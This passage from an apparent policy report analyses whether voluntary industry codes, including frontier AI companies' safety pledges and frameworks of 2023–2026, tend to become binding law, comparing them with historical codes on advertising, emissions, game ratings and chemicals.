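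But in February 2025, Wildeford did not think the process would happen automatically. He argued that it depends on the public and governments paying attention, and that competition tempts each company to cut corners while its rivals are careful. Google had just dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. He also doubted there was time for the usual sequence, because aviation had decades to develop its standards and AI might not. The state laws fit his account well. At the federal level, the only binding rules to follow the 2023 pledge lasted about 15 months.

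The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more comfortable with self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pledge a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but cautions that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued for "self-policing" on the grounds that models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. This argument has some merit, since the companies employ much of the available expertise. Yet the Joint Commitment relies on outside auditors and the June order on government reviewers, so the administration evidently thinks outsiders can learn something useful.

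Amodei signed the Joint Commitment and then asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. For a company worried about its competitors, as Anthropic was when it dropped its promise to pause, a law has an advantage over a pledge because it also binds those competitors.

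David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that small rivals can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers far more easily than a new competitor can. A compulsory wait could also protect whichever company is ahead. But Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier developers, and a government with power to block training could block Anthropic's. Whether a law based on the plan would favour large companies would depend on details such as the size threshold for its duties and who chose the evaluators.

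Sacks's argument is also not a defence of the Joint Commitment, because companies can shape a pledge at least as easily as a law. Six companies signed this one at the White House without a vote in Congress.

### Did the pledge keep a law away?

Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law before the Joint Commitment and had still passed none two months later. This does not show whether the pledge prevented a law or made no difference.

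The timing suggests that the signing made little difference in the autumn of 2026. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. A day after that article, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the November elections "essentially shut". The Senate had already blocked a Republican's bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Early on 29 September, hours before the White House meeting, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled.

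According to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026), Warner had originally planned to make his request on 24 September, so the clash with the signing seems to have been partly an accident of scheduling.

The timing isn't conclusive, though, because senators who knew a pledge was coming might have felt less need to compromise. It would help to know when the White House and the companies began to negotiate, and who in Congress knew about the talks.

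Better evidence would come from lawmakers who changed their minds and cited the pledge as the reason, much as Senator Lieberman did with his video game bill in 1994. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who praised the industry's "statement of principles" after the White House meeting and did not commit to any legislation. But Johnson also said that consensus in Congress had been elusive, so he might not have committed to legislation even without the pledge.

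The companies' own papers could show whether they hoped to avoid a law, as the European carmakers' papers did. The six companies probably had different motives. Anthropic was openly asking for legislation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology leaders' warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The pledge may therefore be more a result of the lack of a law than a cause of it, as Lyon argued about American voluntary environmental programmes. Trump, however, opposed a law from the start, so he probably preferred a voluntary scheme.

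A pledge and a law did coexist on the subject of sexual images made without consent. In September 2024 several AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would act against such images, for instance by removing nude images from training data where appropriate. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing sexual images without consent a crime, including those made with AI, and required platforms to remove them on request. The pledge did not prevent the law, but the law dealt mainly with people who post images and the platforms that host them, and it imposed little on the companies that build models. It also had far more support in both parties than any frontier safety bill.

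A fairer test will come in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were already preparing for this in early October, despite their warm welcome at the White House. If members who once supported compulsory reviews withdraw their support and cite the companies' new auditors, the pledge will have helped prevent a law. The survey experiments on voluntary codes suggest this could happen. If both houses pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will be the simpler explanation for the lack of a law.

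If a company misses a deadline in its pledge and support for a bill then rises, that would suggest that confidence in the pledge had been holding support down. The evidence would be stronger if no new accident happened at about the same time.

### Pledges in Paris and Scotland

AI companies signed two more pledges in Europe in late 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

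The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December, after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed. The developers promised to keep humans in control of AI and to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. It is too early to know whether any government will turn either pledge into law. Lawmakers who tried would have to write most of the detail themselves, because neither pledge supplies it.

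## What separated the codes that became law from those that did not

AI companies' safety frameworks gained legal force within about two years, but Congress has passed no frontier safety law to back the pledges AI companies have made to the White House since 2023. The table compares these two cases with the older ones on seven conditions that might explain the difference.

"Target" means the code contained a number or test, and people outside the firms could see when firms missed it. "Threat" means officials or legislators had threatened or drafted a law. "Disaster" covers accidents, attacks and scandals shortly before the code or the law. "Outsiders" means many relevant firms never joined. "Leaders" means leading firms asked for a law. "Enforcer" means a public body already had powers over the subject. "Constitution" means free-speech or similar protections restricted lawmakers. The years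 run from the code's start to the law or legal recognition, or to 2026 if neither came.

| Code and starting year | Outcome | Years | Target | Threat | Disaster | Outsiders | Leaders | Enforcer | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety frameworks, 2023 | Hardened | 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| NIST cybersecurity framework, US, 2014 | Hardened for federal agencies | 3 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
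| Chemical security, US, 2002 | Partly hardened, partly replaced; law lapsed | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Food advertising to children, Britain, 2017 | Replaced | 5 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Game ratings, Britain, 2003 | Hardened | 7 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disinformation, EU, 2018 | Hardened | 7 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Hate speech, EU, 2016 | Hardened | 9 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
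| Car emissions, EU, 1998 | Replaced | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| General advertising, Britain, 1962 | Hardened | 26 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tobacco advertising, Britain, 1971 | Replaced | 31 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI pledges to the White House, 2023 | Voluntary | 3 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Privacy codes, US, 2012 | Stalled | 14 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
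| Food advertising to children, US, 2006 | Voluntary | 20 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Game ratings, US, 1994 | Voluntary | 32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Responsible Care, US, 1989 | Voluntary | 37 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| General advertising, US, 1971 | Voluntary | 55 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Several of these entries are judgement calls, and sixteen well-documented cases are not a random sample. Ten of the codes hardened into law or were replaced by one, after a median of seven years. The other six are all American, and only Congress could have passed a national law on any of them. Of the eight American schemes in the table, only the chemical security code led to an act of Congress that imposed requirements on companies, and that law has lapsed.

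The difficulty of passing a law seems to matter at least as much as anything about the code, and none of the seven conditions separates the two groups as neatly. A British government usually has the votes to pass its bills, whereas in the United States one senator was enough to let the chemical security rules expire. Congress can still act, as it did when it made the toy safety standard mandatory in 2008.

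### Threats, and where codes appear

Almost every code in the table had a threat of legislation behind it, so the threat can't explain why only some became law. Threats were this common partly because industries seldom write codes unless they feel threatened. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, drew on a 1999 survey that found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes.

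Those codes appeared mainly in industries that the public distrusted. The American Petroleum Institute launched its code in 1990, a year after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Forestry and paper companies acted after polls found that about 55 per cent of people thought the industry did not manage forests sustainably. Chemical, oil and forestry companies also sell mostly to other companies, so people hear about their accidents but rarely notice their products. A few large firms dominate each of these industries. These firms suffer most from their industry's bad reputation, and they can afford to run a code.

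Drug companies had no plans for an environmental code, although a 1998 study estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. According to Nash, this was because patients experience the benefits of medicines for themselves. The textile industry did have a code, which about a third of its association's members had joined, mainly to impress clothing brands and stand out from cheap imports.

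Nash suggests that codes serve mainly to deflect regulation, but did not track whether laws followed. The cases in the table differ in what happened to the threat of regulation after firms responded. Senator Lieberman dropped his video game bill when the ratings came into use, and the European Commission waited nine years before announcing binding limits for cars. Labour, by contrast, won power in 1997 after promising to ban tobacco advertising and had the votes to do it. A threat is a good predictor of a code and can make the code stricter, as it did with the carmakers, but it is a poor predictor of a law unless the people who made the threat still want the law later and can pass it.

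### Codes that failed

Voluntary codes often fail. McCarthy and Morling assessed 161 schemes in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a report for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity. They found that 82 per cent did poorly on at least one of three measures: whether firms met the targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how many firms joined.

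A code's effect depends on how many firms join, how strict its terms are and how many members comply. Suppose half of an industry's firms, all the same size, join a code to cut emissions by 20 per cent, and four fifths of them keep the promise. If no other firm cuts its emissions, the industry's total falls by only 8 per cent.

Of the schemes scored on each measure, 64 per cent met no more than half of their targets, 57 per cent attracted no more than half of the relevant firms, and 78 per cent asked for either little beyond what firms would have done anyway or too little to meet the policy goal. The EPA's 33/50 Program, for example, met its target for toxic chemicals a year early, but 40 per cent of the reduction between 1988 and 1993 had come before the programme was fully under way.

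These figures are rougher than they look. McCarthy and Morling searched the web and kept the 161 schemes for which they found enough information, some of it from newspapers or the industries themselves. They could score only 16 per cent of the schemes on all three measures, which probably hides some poor results. But schemes that attract published criticism may be easier to find than schemes that work without attracting attention. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental law, and the review criticises the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Some scores look harsh. A British scheme to cut grocery packaging and food waste met two of its three targets but scored low because it missed the most important one.

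The review supports the idea that threats improve codes. Among schemes backed by other rules, financial incentives or a threat of regulation, 66 per cent did poorly on at least one measure, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. But the rest included schemes for which McCarthy and Morling found no information about threats or incentives.

The scores do not record whether a law replaced each scheme, so the review does not show how often codes harden into law. But its case studies mention later laws, and the 33 British ones allow a rough count.

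| How well the code met its targets | British case studies | Followed by a binding rule or tax by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 21 | 8 |
| Moderately or well | 9 | 1 |
| Not scored | 3 | 0 |

The eight failed codes that led to law covered tobacco advertising, smoking in pubs and restaurants, cigarette machines, sunbeds, lobbying, plastic bags, food hygiene ratings and greenhouse gas reporting. The rules on plastic bags and hygiene ratings at first applied only in Wales. The exception among the better codes was an agreement on energy use in the chemical industry, which ended when a tax on industrial energy began in 2001. Ministers had also announced or proposed laws on pub companies, payday loans and late payment of suppliers.

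Failure appears to make a law more likely, but most of the failed codes had still not led to one. The British drug industry's code on promoting medicines, for example, dates from 1958. It continued even after a parliamentary committee concluded in 2005 that self-regulation was not working satisfactorily and a later review found major companies breaking the code systematically.

The link between failure and law may also be weaker than it appears, because officials who want a law have a reason to look for evidence that a code has failed, while a code that no one wants to replace may go unchecked. For example, some of the evidence against the code on cigarette machines came from the health department.

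### Codes that worked

A successful code can remove the case for a law. In 1991 British newspapers promised to raise the recycled content of their paper to 40 per cent by 2000. They had made almost no progress by the end of 1993, when the environment secretary threatened to regulate. They then reached the target four years early. In 2000 Parliament considered a bill that would have required 80 per cent by 2010, but the government chose a new voluntary agreement instead, and the newspapers were ahead of schedule on that one too.

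A measurable target helped in this case because everyone could see the lack of progress in 1993 and the improvement afterwards. The same kind of evidence hurt European carmakers and helped American game publishers in the Supreme Court. A target therefore makes it harder to dispute whether a code is working, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a law will follow. It can also predict what a law will contain, as when the EU kept the carmakers' measure, grams per kilometre.

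Firms can still choose a flattering way to present a number. In 2008, British supermarkets promised to halve their use of plastic bags from the 2006 level by spring 2009. They reported a cut of 48 per cent, but that figure compared one May with another, and the fall over the whole year was about 41 per cent. Bag use soon began to rise again. When Wales introduced a compulsory charge in 2011, bag use there fell by almost 80 per cent in a year.

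Lawmakers sometimes copy a code because they think it works. Parliament gave Britain's game ratings legal force without deciding that they had failed, and it left advertising complaints with the industry's own body after decades of experience. California, by contrast, made AI safety frameworks compulsory because the main developers already had them, not because anyone had shown that they made models safer.

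### Outsiders and firms that want a law

A code can work for its members and still lead to a law because of the firms outside it. Czech detergent makers agreed in 1995 to reduce phosphates, which pollute rivers, and by 2005 members of their association no longer sold laundry detergents containing them. But the members' share of the country's producers had fallen from almost 90 per cent to 50, and outsiders were selling more detergents with phosphates, so the government imposed a phosphate limit on everyone.

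In 2007, European makers of household appliances refused to renew their energy-efficiency agreements, even though they had met their targets and covered 90 per cent of the market. They asked for binding standards that would also apply to importers. The EU adopted limits for refrigerators two years later.

Taylor (2013), in *An Evidence Base and Critique for Environmental Regulatory Reform*, interviewed senior people in British companies and trade associations. Five strongly preferred voluntary regulation, seven had serious doubts about whether it worked, and 19 had no general preference. Interviewees liked voluntary schemes for their flexibility and lower burdens, and direct regulation for its stability and level playing field.

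An industry that asks for a law doesn't always get one. In 1995 British suppliers of the plastic film that farmers wrap around silage set up a scheme to collect and recycle it, paid for by a charge on each sale. Suppliers outside the scheme undercut them. The industry repeatedly asked the government for a supporting law, did not get one, and suspended the scheme in early 1997. In 2011 a group accounting for about 70 per cent of the compost and similar products sold in Britain asked ministers to consider legislating on peat, because otherwise investing in alternatives made no commercial sense. The government kept its voluntary approach.

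Leading firms may therefore change sides because of outsiders, and their support makes a law easier to pass and affects its content. American chemical companies backed the drafts that put the homeland security department in charge, and British game publishers got their own ratings written into law instead of a rival's.

### Enforcers and constitutional limits

Existing regulators seem to affect what form a law takes more than whether it passes. Britain already had bodies that could enforce rules on games and advertising, so Parliament could make the industry's systems binding without building new ones. The EU had no equivalent for car emissions or online platforms and legislated anyway. In American advertising, the FTC's existing powers may even have made a new law seem unnecessary.

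A code can also become hard to avoid while remaining legally voluntary if large companies require their suppliers or distributors to follow it. Responsible Care required American chemical makers to check their distributors' practices, and distributors that failed could lose their suppliers. Nash thinks this is why the distributors' association adopted much tougher checks than the chemical makers applied to themselves. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get their environmental management certified.

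Constitutional limits come closest to predicting which codes will not become lasting law. Free-speech law restricted what American legislators could do about games and advertising, and all three codes in those areas have stayed voluntary. Constitutional limits explain little else, because none protected Responsible Care or stopped Congress from regulating privacy. Weaker protections can still shape a law's content. For example, the EU's lawmakers kept the disinformation code voluntary and did not ban false statements that were otherwise legal.

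### Do strict rules follow disasters?

Many industries accepted strict outside oversight only after serious incidents, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The United States, for example, began requiring approval for new drugs only after a drug called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961 led to a further requirement that drugs work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise describes the regime for commercial nuclear power as reactive.

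Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed that flying would not reach its commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety. Decades later, accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon led to much stricter standards.

A few famous examples can't show that strict oversight usually follows a disaster, because they leave out the disasters that didn't lead to it. After a scandal over faulty French breast implants, a British review called in 2013 for urgent legislation on cosmetic treatments such as wrinkle fillers. A health minister agreed that the government had to step in, but the RSPB's account two years later mentions no new law. The examples also leave out strict laws that were passed without a disaster. The EU's fines for carmakers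 and Britain's bans on tobacco advertising and indoor smoking all followed years of accumulating evidence.

Disasters were no more common among the codes in the table that became law than among those that stayed voluntary. A disaster clearly preceded the code or the law in two of the ten cases that became law, and arguably in two more, compared with three of the six that stayed voluntary. One reason is that a disaster can lead to a voluntary code as easily as to a law. Bhopal led to both in the United States, and American nuclear companies set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

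Disasters probably matter most when a proposal is already waiting. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, four years before the sulfanilamide deaths. NIST had already published its cybersecurity framework when the theft of millions of federal personnel records was discovered in 2015, and the president later required agencies to use it. A disaster can affect a law's timing and strictness, but much of the law's content may already exist.

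### Frontier AI on the same conditions

California and New York passed the first AI safety laws without a disaster to prompt them, before the hacking incidents of 2026. California's officials proposed much stricter rules after those incidents. So far this looks more like the history of aviation regulation than that of medicines, though the incidents killed nobody and the stricter rules have not passed.

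AI safety frameworks lack a target like the carmakers' 140 grams. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AI companies define what safety means, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Outsiders can see that a company has missed a deadline for publishing a framework, but they can seldom show that the framework has failed. Binding law is therefore less likely to replace a framework after an obvious failure, unless that failure is an accident.

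The White House pledges have had several of the conditions that favour a law, including a scandal, firms outside the pledge and a leading company asking for binding rules. They have still not become law, which fits the poor record of other American codes that depended on Congress.

A code should be easier to agree on because there are few frontier developers, for the reasons Nash gives. The industry's reputation depends mostly on a few large companies, which can pay for safety work. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. This gives careful developers a reason to want their rivals bound, as the appliance makers did. New companies can also reach the frontier, so a code that covers every leading developer today may not do so next year.

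AI also changes much faster than the products in the older cases. A gram of carbon dioxide meant the same thing in 2008 as in 1998, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as companies alter their models and the software around them. Such rapid change strengthens the case for requiring a process instead of fixed thresholds, but it also makes the usual wait for a law a bigger problem. At the median of seven years, the frameworks of 2023 would have become law in 2030.

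Several governments can regulate the same AI companies, which helps explain why the frameworks hardened so quickly. Congress could block a federal law but did not stop California, and New York then copied much of California's text. But an industry code can't do everything a government can. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers 20 ways of governing AI models while they are running and rates self-regulation the weakest of four approaches. Three of the 20 need a trusted outside verifier, which pure self-regulation does not provide. Another would allow models to run only in particular jurisdictions, and a group of companies has no power to draw or enforce those boundaries.

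The companies' policies are a better guide to what the American laws contain than to whether those laws would pass. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered in the policies, the laws and the EU's code. The California and New York laws covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security about as fully as the companies' policies did, but left out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the policies covered in part. The EU's code went further than the policies on misuse and unintended behaviour.
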